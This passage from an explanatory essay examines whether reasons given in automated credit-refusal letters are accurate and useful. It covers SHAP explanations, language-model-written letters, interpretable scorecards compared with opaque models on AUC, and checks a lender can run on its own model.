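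This is a single case, and Phi-2 is far weaker than current models. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the strongest current models rarely reverse a feature's direction. But the case shows that a restrictive prompt does not guarantee an accurate letter. Pratama and Tseng had told Phi-2 to translate the scores without adding inferences, and had set it to give the same answer every time, so running it again would have repeated the same mistakes.

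The prompt can also introduce a second comparison. Van den Bulck and colleagues supplied the averages for accepted applicants alongside the three largest SHAP values. This helps a language model write something concrete, such as that the applicant's income is below that average. But the SHAP values may come from a comparison with different people, so a below-average income could still have counted in the applicant's favour, in which case it would not be a reason for the refusal even though the statement about it is true.

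### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin's alternative to post hoc explanation is a model that people can read directly. For a lender, this could be a scorecard, which adds up points for each feature, or an additive model, in which a feature's points can also follow a curve. Part of her evidence that such models can match opaque ones comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to explain an opaque model of home-equity lending. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as opaque models. FICO gave the team a special award.

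Newer comparisons on credit data look less favourable to simple models. They measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Blattner and colleagues, credit cards | Logistic regression, 44 features | 0.820 |
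| | XGBoost, 652 features | 0.871 |
| Pratama and Tseng, consumer loans | Logistic regression | 0.866 |
| | Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 |
| | Combination of five models | 0.954 |

The difference affects applicants as well as lenders. At the cutoffs Pratama and Tseng used, logistic regression would have refused 570 of the 5,095 people in the test data who repaid their loans, while the combined model would have refused 40. But the combined model missed more defaults, 473 compared with 364. The gap in mistaken refusals is the best reply to Rudin, because an accurate reason does little for someone who should have received the loan. The size of that gap depends on the cutoffs, which the researchers chose by a statistical rule that does not account for the cost of each kind of mistake.

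However, some interpretable models can do better than plain logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so unless someone prepares the data to allow it, it can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off, as a good scorecard or additive model can. Neither study tested such a model against the opaque ones on equal terms, but there is a hint in Blattner and colleagues' results. One company in their study designed a model for interpretability, using only 20 features. Blattner and colleagues don't identify its score, but the lowest AUC among the six company models was 0.844, so its improvement over logistic regression was at least about half as large as XGBoost's.

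Added complexity also doesn't always bring much benefit. Compared with the random forest, Pratama and Tseng's combined model caught six more defaults and wrongly refused four fewer people out of 6,517. Such a small gain would be a weak reason for a lender to make its system harder to explain.

These results don't refute Rudin's claim, but they show that a lender has to test it on its own data. If a scorecard performs about as well as the opaque model, the lender has little reason to accept the opaque model's greater risk of giving false reasons in refusal letters. If the scorecard performs much worse, the lender has to weigh the extra wrongful refusals against that risk.

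An interpretable model also leaves some of the earlier choices open. The second invented lender uses a scorecard, yet its applicant's top reason differs between the two comparisons in the official commentary. Even on logistic regression, pairs of the best tools in Blattner and colleagues' study agreed on only 2.4 of four reasons. The advantage of a scorecard is that the lender can publish the whole table of points, so applicants and regulators can check the reasons in the letter without relying on any tool.

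### Whether a true reason is enough to contest a refusal

Suppose the late payment on the invented applicant's record is a bank's mistake. The lender mentions the late payment in its refusal letter, the applicant proves the mistake, and the lender corrects the record. The lender then refuses again, so the correction has not helped the applicant get credit.

Even a reason that would justify the refusal by itself can mislead applicants about what they need to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the US. Their assets are above the limit, and they own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model explains, correctly, that their assets are too high. If they bring their assets below the limit and apply again, they will still be refused because of the home.

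Arunkumar V studied seven sets of rules, three for US benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of them, when a refusal had several independent reasons, changing the fact behind any one reason almost never reversed it. He then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Of the explanations of such refusals that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% did not mention enough for the person to reverse the decision.

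The strongest models did much better, giving enough reasons in 92% to 99% of cases. Asking for every applicable rule also helped most of the models that had left some out. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for spotting the failures, because the reasons usually were correct. But a strong language model could spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

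These were not credit decisions, and a credit model usually adds up risks instead of applying separate rules. But lenders also use fixed rules, such as automatic refusal after a bankruptcy, and an applicant who fails two of them is in the same position as the family. The second invented lender's applicant also has to correct two problems, so a letter giving only one true reason would not be enough.

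Contesting a decision can also mean arguing that the lender was wrong to count something. Even a faithful explanation is of limited use here, because it describes what the model did but not whether the model was right to do it. The invented lender's 40 points might reflect years of evidence that people with full cards and short histories often default, or they might come from a flaw in the training data, with such people actually repaying as reliably as anyone else. The formula is the same in both cases, so SHAP values, counterfactuals and even a published scorecard would be too.

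*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the EU's data protection law requires of explanations, includes a typical SHAP chart for a refused applicant. The chart starts from an average score of 0.70 for "good credit" and shows how each feature moved this applicant towards 0.32. A lawyer could use it to see which features to question. To show that one of them should not have counted, the lawyer would need other evidence, such as the repayment records of similar borrowers, which the lender has and the applicant does not.

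An accurate explanation is therefore most useful for correcting mistakes in the applicant's data, provided that it covers everything that decided the case and includes the values the lender used. Someone with high card balances can't find a mistake in the reason "high card balances," but can find one in "card balances of $9,400" if the true figure is $4,900. The explanation also shows applicants which of the lender's criteria they could challenge, but doesn't give them grounds for the challenge. The European right to have a person review the decision matters for this reason, as long as the reviewer can obtain evidence about the model and has the authority to overrule it.

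### Checks a lender can run now

A lender can run its own model as often as it likes, so it can check the reasons in its refusal letters without waiting for better explanation methods. Most of these checks come from the studies above.

| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Correct each stated reason in the applicant's data, alone and together with the others, and run the model again | Reasons that raised the score but did not affect the decision, such as the late payment |
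| Correct features that the letter leaves out, alone and in pairs | Missing reasons, and features that matter only in combination |
| Find past applicants who match on all the stated reasons, and see whether the model would approve them | Letters that leave out something important |
| Repeat the calculation with another reasonable group of narrow passers | Reasons that depend on the choice of comparison |
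| Compare the tool's reasons with randomly chosen features and closely correlated ones | Tools that do no better than chance, or that name a stand-in for the real reason |
| Compare the finished text with the list of reasons for missing, added or reversed ones | Mistakes by a language model |
| Ask someone who has seen only the letter to identify the features behind it | Wording that is too vague, or a familiar reason used in place of the real one |

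The first two checks would have been enough for the invented lender, because its model has only three yes/no features and eight runs cover every possible applicant. A model with 652 features has more than 200,000 pairs of features. A lender could still test every pair for a sample of letters, but it could not try every larger combination. It could start with groups of related features, since Blattner and colleagues found that changing single features in a complex model often has little effect.

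A letter can fail a check and still be true. If either of two problems is enough for a refusal, correcting only one will change nothing, even though both are genuine reasons. The lender then has to look at combinations of problems before deciding what to write. Similarly, if changing the comparison group changes the leading reason, the lender can list both reasons, as long as both pass the first check.

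Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing the language model's text with a fixed template when the prose contains mistakes. Their automatic checks would have blocked Phi-2's letter. A template can't help when the reasons themselves are wrong. The lender should then hold the letter back until someone has worked out the real reasons. If nobody can do so within the 30 days US law normally allows, the lender should not use that model to refuse people credit.
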